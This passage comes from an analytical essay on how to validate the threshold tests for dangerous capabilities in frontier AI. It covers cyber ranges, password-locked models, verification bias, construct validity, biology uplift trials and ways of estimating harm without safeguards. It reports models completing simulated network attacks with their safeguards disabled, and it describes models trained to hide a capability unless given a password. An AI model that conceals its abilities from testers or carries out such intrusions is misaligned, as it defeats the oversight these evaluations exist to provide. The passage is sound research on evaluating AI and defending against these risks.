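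A retest is only fair if the evaluator keeps the exact version of the model that the developer tested. AISI got stronger results from a version of Claude Mythos Preview saved later in its development under the same name. The evaluator also has to set a time limit. Success with tools invented a year after release doesn't show that the original testers were careless, but attackers will have those tools too if the model is still available. A capability claim could therefore cover what anyone can elicit within, say, a year of release, with the retest at the end of that year.

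Expert judgement comes last because experts estimate what a model could do instead of observing it. Expert judgement is hard to avoid for biological weapons, which have no safe end-to-end test. Before reading the model's answers, the experts should state which errors would cause an attack to fail. They should then read the answers without knowing the developer's verdict.

### A simulated attack from start to finish

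Computer security has the best end-to-end tests, because evaluators can build a whole network and let a model attack it. AISI's *The Last Ones* is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. It has about 20 machines in four sections, and a model must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each run allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the cap on the narrow tasks.

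AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. By July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had published results for Kimi K3, a Chinese model about to be released with open weights. In that joint evaluation, they tested the American closed models with their safeguards disabled (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026).

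| Reported | Model | Complete attacks | Average progress, out of 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| July 2026 | Most capable American models | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

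Ten runs give only a rough success rate. Three successes are compatible with a true rate between 7 and 65 percent, and six with a rate between 26 and 88 percent. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported an earlier result of two successes in ten for GPT-5.5, and chance alone could explain the difference from the later three. This imprecision matters a lot if the threshold requires a model to carry out such an attack reliably, but little if the model only has to be capable of it, since one genuine success is enough to show that.

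Failures on the range are harder to interpret. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a model may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't sustain a long plan. A second range, *Cooling Tower*, simulates an attack on industrial control systems. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial part, so its failure was no evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. The later checkpoint finished the range in three of ten attempts.

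Success on *The Last Ones* is also limited evidence. The test has no defenders, the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and AISI deliberately built in a route to the goal. Finishing shows that a model can attack a small, poorly protected network once someone has given it access, but falls far short of showing that it could break into a well-defended company.

AISI spent five months building a harder range, *Zero Energy*, with stronger defences and no planted route. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved the range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The models started without login credentials and had to get into the research part of the network to obtain an administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. Help Net Security's *AI models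 crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable for the models, whose results could improve with larger budgets or human guidance, but it doesn't apply to real networks, some of which would be harder to attack. The test range had automated protection but no human or AI team to respond to intrusions, and AISI had switched off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation. AISI also intended the models to break into the outer machines first, but a misconfigured router let them reach internal ones without doing so. Even after an end-to-end success, someone therefore needs to check which parts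 of the attack the model actually carried out.

OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyberattacks in September. *Zero Energy* comes close to the ideal check of that classification, since a separate organisation ran a demanding test with the safeguards off a few months later. The result supports the claim that the model is unusually capable, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that the range can be used to distinguish between models. But AISI didn't design the range around OpenAI's definition of Critical, so the result can't confirm the classification by itself.

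### Models with a planted capability

Every standard described so far can miss a capability, and nobody knows how often. Researchers can get around this by creating models whose abilities they already know. They train a model to have a particular skill, hide the skill, and see whether a tester finds it.

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues tried a version of this with password-locked models, which are language models trained to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password. Further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough. They warned that this may be less reliable when nobody can supply good demonstrations, for example because the model is better at the task than the people testing it.

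The same idea might extend to a whole threshold test, though this is an inference. Suppose an outside group prepares 40 models. It plants and hides a harmless but difficult skill, such as programming in an invented language, in 20 of them and gives the other 20 similar training without the skill. The developer's testers use their normal methods and budget, and don't know which models are which. If they find the skill in 18 of the 20 models that have it and report it in one of the 20 that don't, the test's measured sensitivity is 90 percent and its measured specificity is 95 percent. With so few models, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent, but the group knows which models have the skill and doesn't have to wait for any harm to find out whether the test was right.

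However, a planted skill may be easier or harder to find than a natural one. A password locks the whole skill at once, so a little training may restore all of it. In an ordinary model, a dangerous capability may consist of several half-learned skills that become useful only with the right tools. The group should therefore hide the skill in several ways and report the results for each, since a tester who finds every password-locked skill may still miss one that depends on unusual tools.

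### When evaluators check only the positives

Developers have more reason to keep studying a model that a test flagged than one it cleared. The same imbalance occurs in medicine, where patients who test positive often get a definitive examination, such as a biopsy, while those who test negative go home without one. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) traces the study of this problem, known as verification bias, to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983.

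Suppose developers have tested 100 models. Evaluators check all 20 positives against a reference standard, but only 10 randomly chosen negatives out of 80.

| Test result | Models | Checked | Capable among those checked | Estimated capable in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20 | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Negative | 80 | 10 | 1 | 8 |

Someone who counts only the checked models will find 17 capable ones, of which the test flagged 16, for a sensitivity of 94 percent. But if one in ten of the checked negatives is capable, the 80 negatives probably include about eight capable models. The corrected figure is:

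sensitivity = (20 × 0.8) / (20 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.1) = 16 / 24 = 67 percent

Specificity, by contrast, rises when the full set is counted. The test cleared nine of the 13 checked models without the capability, or 69 percent, but an estimated 72 of 76 in the full set, or 95 percent. The figures from the checked models alone greatly overstate how well the test catches dangerous models and greatly understate how well it clears safe ones.

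The correction assumes that, among models with the same test result, whether evaluators check a model does not depend on whether it has the capability. This is usually called the Begg and Greenes assumption. Random selection ensures that it holds. Evaluators may also check some kinds of model more often than others, as long as they record each model's kind and make a separate estimate for each kind. Suppose 20 of the 80 negatives fell just short of the passing score. Evaluators check five of these and find one capable model, then check five of the other 60 and find none. They should estimate four missed models rather than eight, which gives a sensitivity of 80 percent. If they had picked the ten on a hunch and kept no record of why, no formula could correct the result.

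Finding one capable model among ten negatives is also weak evidence. The 80 negatives could include anywhere from 1 to 34 capable models, so the test's sensitivity could be anywhere from 32 to 94 percent. If evaluators checked 40 negatives and found four capable models, the best estimate would still be 67 percent, but the range would narrow to 52–80 percent. Checking more negatives is therefore more useful than further confirming the positives. Negatives may also be easier for outsiders to check, because developers release cleared models without the extra safeguards.

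The calculation assumes that the reference standard is always right, but it will miss some capabilities. The four models that tested positive but were not confirmed might have the capability, so 80 percent is a minimum for the positive predictive value. If the standard misses the same share of capable models among positives and negatives, the sensitivity estimate is unaffected. It probably misses a larger share among the negatives, because a capability that the first test missed is likely to be harder to elicit. In that case the true sensitivity is below 67 percent.

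### Whether the test measures the right thing

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A test can agree with the reference standard and still measure something else. More capable models tend to be better at almost everything, so a history quiz might identify the models that can help with biological weapons fairly well. The quiz would fail if a developer trained a model that was excellent at biology but poor at history.

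Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, takes two requirements from psychology. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other, which is convergent validity. They should also agree more with each other than with tests of different abilities, which is discriminant validity. The simplest way to express both is a latent factor model:

x = Lf + e

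Here x is a list of a model's scores on several tests, f is a shorter list of its underlying abilities, and e is measurement error (not the effectiveness of safeguards). The numbers in the table L, called loadings, show how strongly each score depends on each ability. Researchers estimate them from the scores of many models. If two biology tests are valid, both should have high loadings on the same ability, and a cyber test should have a lower loading on it.

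A simpler calculation shows how general ability can hide what two tests specifically share. Suppose two biology tests have a correlation of 0.85 with each other and 0.75 with a cyber test, and all three have a correlation of 0.85 with a general measure of capability. After controlling for general capability, the correlation between the biology tests falls to 0.46, and their correlation with the cyber test falls to 0.10. The biology tests measure something specific, which was hard to see from the small gap between the raw correlations, but general ability accounts for most of their raw agreement.

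Kearns found a similar pattern in real data from 19 general reasoning tasks on a public leaderboard. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, or 0.48 after allowing for model size. In a standard factor model, a single factor explained 72 percent of the variation the tasks shared, and it partly reflected size. When Kearns added size to the factor model and allowed for a curved relationship between ability and scores, the two largest factors explained 41 and 36 percent. This is a master's thesis on general benchmarks, so its figures don't carry over to tests of dangerous capabilities. Threshold tests also have far fewer results to analyse, and developers choose which models to release, which distorts the sample.

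There is some convergent evidence in computer security. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on its own tasks, including attacks on current software with no planted flaw. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three sets of tests, and that success on the easiest of the real-software tasks rose from 14 to 63 percent. The two models rank in the same order on AISI's range. But the results would agree just as well if both organisations were measuring general ability, because GPT-6 Astra is probably more capable in most respects.

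Discriminant evidence has to come from models with uneven abilities. An evaluator could look for models that are strong in biology but weak in computer security, or the reverse, and check whether each threshold test tracks the ability it is meant to measure. The evaluator could also check whether a threshold test predicts the reference result better than a general capability score does. Kearns ran a comparable check by predicting scores on tasks left out of the analysis. Predictions from model size alone had an average squared error of 3.56, compared with 1.16 for predictions from the estimated abilities. An existing method that also estimates abilities had an error of 1.47, which was not a statistically significant difference from Kearns's method. If a biology test doesn't predict the reference result better than a general score does, the developer has no evidence that the test detects anything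 specific to biological weapons.

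## Using human trials as the standard of comparison

A model can do well on biology tests and still be of little use to someone in a laboratory. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions. It was unclear at the time whether such a model could help a novice do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Researchers can test this with an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who do not.

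### How an uplift trial works

The participants should resemble the people in the threat model. Researchers randomly assign them to two groups, so that any difference in skill or motivation between the groups is due to chance. Both groups get the resources an attacker would have anyway, usually the internet without AI tools, and one group also gets the model. The task is harmless but needs skills similar to those the dangerous task would need. For example, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small trial in which volunteers tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Ideally, the people who score the results don't know which participants had the model.

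Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend reporting the effect as a ratio:

U = performance with the model / performance without it

If 10 percent of the control group and 25 percent of the model group succeed, the ratio U is 2.5. The ratio makes different tasks easy to compare, but it depends heavily on the control group's success rate. Rises from 1 to 5 percent and from 20 to 100 percent are both fivefold. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has given people a new capability. In a small trial, however, the lack of successes could easily be due to chance. If 10 percent of people could do the task unaided, a control group of ten would have no successes about 35 percent of the time.

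Vaccaro and colleagues also want a third condition, in which the model does the task alone. This shows whether people add anything to the model's work or merely pass it on.

The task must be neither too easy nor too hard. In Anthropic's small 2024 laboratory pilot, participants without a model did surprisingly well, so the model had little room to help. A trial is just as uninformative if almost everyone fails.

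An uplift trial tests whether a model significantly helps a particular kind of person, which is close to how many thresholds are worded. It cannot show whether such a person would attempt an attack, which remains a matter of judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial would go with double the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

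### Anthropic's planning trial

In Anthropic's 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4, participants had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. They did no laboratory work. The control group had basic internet resources. The other participants also had Claude, with its research tools and without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

The control group scored 25 percent on average. People using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 percent, an uplift of 1.70, and people using Opus 4 scored 63 percent, an uplift of 2.53, which Anthropic considered too close to its limit of 2.8 to rule the capability out. All participants made critical errors. In its threat analysis, Anthropic had also set an uplift of 5 as the level for significant additional risk. With a control average of 25 percent, even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4, so the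 trial could rule the capability out or leave the question open, but it could not have shown an uplift of 5.

The ratio also depends on how the trial is scored. Vaccaro and colleagues list Claude Sonnet 3.7's uplift as 2.1 from its own system card but 1.5 from the Opus 4 system card, which used an updated rubric. That difference is larger than the gap between Opus 4's result and the limit of 2.8.

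A strength of the trial is that it included both the model Anthropic flagged and one it cleared, Sonnet 4. The flagged model gave more uplift, as expected if the threshold test works, although Anthropic had used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Anthropic acknowledges that a written plan is a weak proxy for an attack, which also takes materials, persistence and practical skill. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested practical skill in what they describe as the largest trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. After giving everyone four hours of training in using AI models, they randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet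 alone. The funders, who included the AI developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, advised on the design but had no authority over it.

From June to August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in the laboratory. Their five tasks used harmless materials to represent the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The first task was basic pipetting, the next three were the core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, and the fifth was measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to find the right materials in an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

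The model group could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and several OpenAI models, including o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. It also got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out in August. All the models ran without safety classifiers. Hong and colleagues do not describe removing refusal training, so their participants, unlike those in Anthropic's trial, may still have met some refusals.

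| Outcome | Internet only | With models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Completed cell culture, among people who followed the full programme | 62.5% | 79.7% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |
| Estimated success on a typical task | Not applicable | Not applicable | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

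The first row is the primary outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, and it shows no benefit from the AI models. The last row gives an 85.5 percent probability that AI models help, estimated with a statistical model that pools all five tasks while allowing for differences between tasks and between people. Hong and colleagues added this analysis because few people had completed the harder tasks, so it deserves less weight than the primary outcome.

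The models helped more with getting started. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The model group also finished cell culture about six days earlier on average. But the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told the Hindustan Times for its article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

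### Larger gains on a screen

A computer-based trial in the same month found much more uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, either with models or without.

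| | Anthropic's planning trial | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 8 to 10 per group | 153 | 57 |
| Task | Written plan for acquiring a weapon | Laboratory work with harmless materials | Questions and programming tasks in biology |
| Models | One Claude model per group | Several from three developers | Several from three developers |
| Safeguards | Removed | Classifiers off | On |
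| Uplift | 2.53 for Opus 4 | 1.42 per typical task | 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |

Zhang and colleagues' participants had many of the same models as Hong's, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4, so the difference in uplift probably comes mostly from the tasks. A model can answer a written question almost by itself, but a novice in a laboratory has to carry out the model's advice and notice when it is wrong. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them. The Hindustan Times reports that on one virology test, novices with models scored 28 percent, experts 22 percent, and the latest models alone 55 to 61 percent. A threshold test that measures only a model's answers may therefore overestimate how much the model helps a novice.

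Safeguards do not explain why the laboratory trial found less uplift, because safeguards were active in the computer-based trial, where 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse.

### Were the 2025 biology results false alarms?

Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High risk in biology that July. Critics can reasonably argue from the laboratory trial that these were false alarms. The threshold for Opus 4 concerned whether it could significantly help people with a basic technical background. In the trial, Hong and colleagues gave such people access to Opus 4 and its main rivals for eight weeks, with no classifiers, and slightly fewer of them completed the core tasks than in the control group.

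The trial's length also suits the threat model, because Anthropic expects attackers to need dozens of answers over weeks or months (*AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*, 2025). The trial's two main intervals both have an upper bound of 2.62, below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable.

A later analysis of what the models told participants also supports the critics. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 post from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues report that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. The participants' poor manual skills were therefore not the only obstacle, because the mid-2025 models also lacked some of the ability that a dangerous model would need.

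The main weakness in this case is that few participants completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8 percent of the control group and 40.4 percent of the model group to do so. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

Four of the nine successes came from the model group. The groups were almost equal in size, so about half of the successes should have come from the model group if the models made no difference, and about two-thirds if the models doubled the chance of success. By a rough calculation, the observed split is about 2.4 times as likely with no effect as with a doubling, and about 30 times as likely with no effect as with a fivefold increase. The trial is therefore weak evidence against a doubling but strong evidence against a fivefold increase.

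The upper limit of 2.62 also doesn't mean that Opus 4 met Anthropic's standard. Anthropic applied its 2.8 limit to scores for written plans, while Hong and colleagues measured the chance of completing laboratory tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to show that a model is safe use equivalence testing, which checks whether the effect lies within limits set beforehand, but Hong and colleagues did not design their trial to test a limit of 2.8.

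The trial covered only part of an attack. It left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project. Small gains could compound over a longer sequence. If an AI model multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent steps, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9. But the trial offers little support for such compounding, because the same statistical model estimated a ratio of 1.32 for completing the three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

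Anthropic's threshold also covers people with more training than most participants. Only 22 of the 153 reported a bachelor's or master's degree, and the researchers excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Someone with a biology degree might recognise bad advice and ask better questions, but would also need less help, so the trial's result could be too low or too high for them.

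It is harder to judge whether the trial drew enough out of the models. About 40 percent of the model group never uploaded an image to an OpenAI or Google model, and a developer's own testers would have got more out of the models. But an attacker without training might use them just as poorly, in which case the measured uplift is the relevant one. Participants who used the models more were also not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. But the trial measured the average participant, whereas an attack would require only one unusually capable or persistent person. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

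The trial also did not test either flagged system on its own. Claude models produced about 26 percent of the model-generated text, and the paper does not list ChatGPT agent among the available models. Still, people who could choose among several leading models probably did at least as well as they would have with Opus 4 alone, so the result is informative about Opus 4.

The Opus 4 result is best classed as unresolved rather than as a false alarm. If Anthropic had claimed that the model would make novices five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, the trial would be good evidence against that claim. But Anthropic said only that it could not rule out significant help, and at the time it described the possibility of AI helping people build such weapons as "uncertain and not yet empirically established". The trial began the following month, so it cannot show that Anthropic misjudged the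 evidence it had. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says the result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect", which leaves room for a smaller effect.

### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Developers cannot run an eight-week trial for every model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its scores on benchmarks, with a regression of this form:

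U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is the model's score on one benchmark, and each β is how much the predicted uplift changes when that score rises by one unit. Researchers would estimate the β values from older models that have both benchmark scores and trial results. For a new model, they would run only the benchmarks, reserving human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift passes a preset level.

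Vaccaro and colleagues propose this regression but do not fit it to data. Doing so would be hard, because their review of past trials contains only nine uplift ratios, from four kinds of task. Claude Sonnet 3.7 appears three times, with uplifts of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.32. Its benchmark scores were presumably the same each time, so they cannot explain the differences. Similarly, the laboratory and computer-based trials found uplifts of about 1.4 and 4.2 with overlapping sets of models. A regression would have to cover only one kind of task, with similar participants and the same scoring, or include differences in these as additional variables.

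Ho and Berg point out in an article for Epoch AI that models have quickly reached the top of most published multiple-choice benchmarks for biological risk. Once every new model scores close to 100 percent, the score cannot distinguish a model that gives a little uplift from one that gives a lot. Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise together as models improve, so a few human trials cannot show which benchmark predicts uplift.

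Imprecise trials would make even a good regression look mediocre. In the laboratory trial, the upper end of the interval for a typical task is 3.5 times the lower end. If every trial had this much error, and the models' true uplift varied by about as much as the error, a regression that predicted true uplift perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.7 with measured uplift.

To validate a threshold test against human trials, researchers could run trials on ten models, including some that the test had cleared. They would first decide how much uplift counts as dangerous and record the test's result for each model. The trials would then show how often the test was right. To validate a regression, they should run trials on models released after the ones used to fit it, and publish its predictions before the trials begin. The predictions should also be more accurate than informed guesses.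 In a survey for the laboratory trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12 percent without models and 27 percent with them, both far too high.

If the control group's success rate were 6.6 percent again, such a study would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling. Testing ten models against a shared control group would require about 3,850 participants. Researchers could use fewer if they chose somewhat easier tasks or counted the steps each person completed.

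They would also have to show that the harmless task predicts performance on the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing tasks by features such as the expertise and materials they require, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar tasks. In an appendix, they suggest a minimum correlation of 0.25. That is too low for deciding on safeguards, because it explains only about 6 percent of the variation in uplift. Since nobody can run a trial of the dangerous task itself, applying results from harmless tasks to building a weapon would still require judgement.

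### Why trials lag behind models

The laboratory trial ended on August 22, 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results almost six months later. Two new models had come out before the last session. A developer has to decide on safeguards before release, but recruiting participants, preparing a laboratory and checking samples all take time. Trials are also rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with such a trial, although Vaccaro and colleagues list earlier ones by OpenAI and Meta.

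The delay matters more because the uplift from one generation of models may not predict the uplift from the next. In a comparison by Rodriguez and colleagues, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method of assembling them, while a 2026 model gets both right. If bad advice held participants back in 2025, newer models might help them more. This finding makes it more plausible that the 2025 warnings were premature, but it also makes the 2025 trial a poor reason to dismiss the positive results of 2026.

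Records from old trials can partly substitute for new trials. Researchers could give each new model the questions that novices asked in 2025 and have experts grade the answers. This would be much faster than a new trial, and closer to real use than a benchmark written by experts. But it would not show how a novice would react to a better answer, or whether the novice could follow it in the laboratory.

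A control group without AI will also become harder to maintain. Hong and colleagues had to block AI search summaries as well as chatbots, and four control participants still reported occasionally using AI tools to help with the study. As more people learn to use AI, it will be harder to find participants whose performance shows what a novice could do without it.

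## Finding out what happens without the safeguards

Uplift trials and safeguards-off tests can support the claim that a model has a dangerous capability. Neither observes Y(0), the harm that would occur if the developer released the flagged model without the triggered safeguards. Medical statisticians have several methods for estimating the same kind of missing outcome from hospital records, though it is an inference that these methods also apply to threshold tests. Some evidence also comes from AI itself, because some companies release comparable models to which nobody can add safeguards afterwards, and because models under test have accidentally reached real systems.

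### Running a test in silence

A hospital can run a new alarm on every incoming patient and keep the results from the staff. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines silent evaluation as prospective testing in the intended clinical setting that does not affect patient care. Since nobody responds to the alarm, it cannot change the outcomes, and an evaluator can calculate its sensitivity and predictive value in the ordinary way. However, Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports huge variations in how researchers run silent trials and what they measure.

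A developer can't find out what happens without safeguards after a positive result on the threshold test it relies on, because it would have to ignore that result. It can find this out for a new test by running it alongside the current one and letting only the current test trigger safeguards. The table gives invented results for 40 models tested this way.

| | Old test positive (safeguards on) | Old test negative (no triggered safeguards) |
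|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 7 models | 5 models |
| New test negative | 3 models | 25 models |

The new test does not affect any outcome, but the old one still triggers safeguards for the ten models in the left-hand column, so only the 30 in the right-hand column show what happens without them. If the five models that only the new test flagged cause more harm than the other 25, the new test is finding dangers that the old one misses. But the three models that only the old test flagged had safeguards, so the record cannot show whether they would have been safe without them. Silent running can therefore help a developer decide whether to add a test, but it helps little in deciding whether to drop one.

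Even the informative comparison is slow. If each of the five models has a 10 percent chance of causing visible harm within two years, there is a 59 percent chance that none of them does. *AI as an intervention* suggests that silent trials in medicine can measure an earlier outcome that correlates with the one of interest. For a threshold test, the earlier outcome could be material help to would-be attackers, which reviewers can look for in the models' conversations.

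A silent run also leaves out the people who would use the result. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that silent deployment can measure a tool's diagnostic performance and technical reliability but cannot directly show that it reduces pathologists' workload. Similarly, a silent run would not show a developer whether its leadership would act on the new test's warnings or explain them away.

Withholding a warning can be unethical. According to *Transforming sepsis management*, silent deployment complicates informed consent and equipoise. Equipoise is uncertainty about which treatment is better, and doctors need it before they assign patients to different treatments. The people an AI-assisted attack would hurt have not agreed to be part of a silent trial. A developer could reduce the problem by sending the new test's results to an outside body, which would disclose any result that passed a level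 set in advance. The employees who decide on the release should not see the results unless the outside body discloses them, since they might respond by tightening the model's protections.

The ethical objection is weaker when a developer runs a new test on a model it has already released, because it did not know the result at the time of release. A serious positive result would still oblige the developer to act, and the model's record after that would no longer show what happens without safeguards.

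### Leaving safeguards off at random

In the cleanest design, the developer would release some of its flagged models, chosen at random, without the triggered safeguards. Random selection would make the protected and unprotected groups alike on average, even in ways nobody had measured. The rate of harm in the unprotected group would be the test's predictive value for harm, and the difference in harm rates between the groups would show how well the safeguards worked.

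In medicine, *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar proposal, that hospitals keep a holdout set, a part of the population that receives no interventions guided by the risk score. Researchers can then update the score without the bias that successful interventions would introduce. The set must be large enough to produce a good updated score, but a larger set means more people go without interventions that could have helped them. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total harm from these two effects can grow in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the size of the population, so a population 1,000 times larger would have only 100 times as much harm. They also give methods for finding the best size and try them on a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

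The argument depends on a large population and tolerable harm to each person, and threshold tests have neither. If flagged models had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe without safeguards and a 0.1 percent chance with them, a trial would need roughly 1,400 flagged models in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. Developers would have to expect about 14 catastrophes in the group without safeguards. No plausible gain in knowledge about a test could justify this. Equipoise is also missing, since a developer with a positive result has already concluded that the model needs safeguards.

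Random assignment can still be used to study some questions about safeguards. A developer could apply the safeguards to a randomly chosen half of the models that its test only narrowly cleared. Nobody would face more risk than under the existing policy. If the other half caused more harm, the developer would know that its test was missing dangerous models. However, it would learn nothing about models far above the threshold, and with a few releases a year it would wait a long time for an answer.

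Developers have many more user accounts than models, so accounts are easier to experiment on. A classifier blocks conversations that score above a threshold, and some conversations near that threshold will be ordinary biology questions that the developer isn't sure are worth blocking. The developer could randomly assign accounts to slightly stricter or looser thresholds within that range, then measure how many legitimate users each one blocks and how many people get around a block by rephrasing. The questions in that range would have to be harmless enough that, if the experiment led to the wrong threshold, the developer could correct the mistake by changing it back.

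A lottery for access could also measure how much defensive work a needless restriction prevents, which matters for the decision claim. If more security researchers qualify for a restricted model than the developer can admit at first, the developer could choose the first group at random and compare how many software flaws the admitted researchers and those still waiting repair in the following months.

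In all of these experiments, people may get around their assigned setting. A blocked user can open a second account or ask a colleague with a looser setting for help. Statisticians call this interference, meaning that one participant's treatment affects another's outcome. It would make the settings look more alike than they are.

### Reweighting the unprotected cases

Where safeguards can't be assigned at random, researchers can look for cases that went without them for other reasons, and use inverse probability weighting to correct for how unrepresentative those cases are.

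In a hypothetical example, developers across the industry have flagged 100 models, half of them far above the threshold and half just above it. They added safeguards to most of the models in the first group but only half of those in the second.

| Test score | Flagged | Unprotected | Harmful among the unprotected | Weight of each unprotected model | Weighted number harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
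| Far above the threshold | 50 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Just above the threshold | 50 | 25 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 35 | 11 | | 40 |

Of the 35 unprotected models, 11 caused harm, or 31 percent. That figure is too low for flagged models in general, because most of the unprotected ones were only just above the threshold. A model far above it had a 10 in 50 chance of going unprotected, so each of those ten models stands for five. Each unprotected model of the other kind stands for two. After weighting, the estimated unprotected risk is 40 percent. The general formula is:

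estimated unprotected risk = (1/n) × Σ I(Aᵢ = 0) × Yᵢ / P(Aᵢ = 0 | Xᵢ)

Here n is the number of flagged models, and A is 0 for a model without the triggered safeguards. I(Aᵢ = 0) equals 1 for such a model and 0 for any other, so protected models drop out of the sum. Y is 1 if the model caused harm, and X is its recorded characteristics, in this case only its score.

*Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2025) sets out three assumptions behind such estimates. The first, consistency, requires that the outcome observed in an untreated case is the one it would have had under the policy in question. This assumption fails if "untreated" covers different conditions. For example, a closed model released with its usual refusal training and an open-weight model that anyone can retrain are both "unprotected", but in different senses.

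The second assumption is exchangeability. Among models with the same recorded characteristics, those that went unprotected must be as dangerous as the rest. If developers skip the safeguards when they privately believe a positive result is mistaken, the unprotected models will be safer than their scores suggest. The third is positivity, which requires that every kind of model has some chance of going unprotected.

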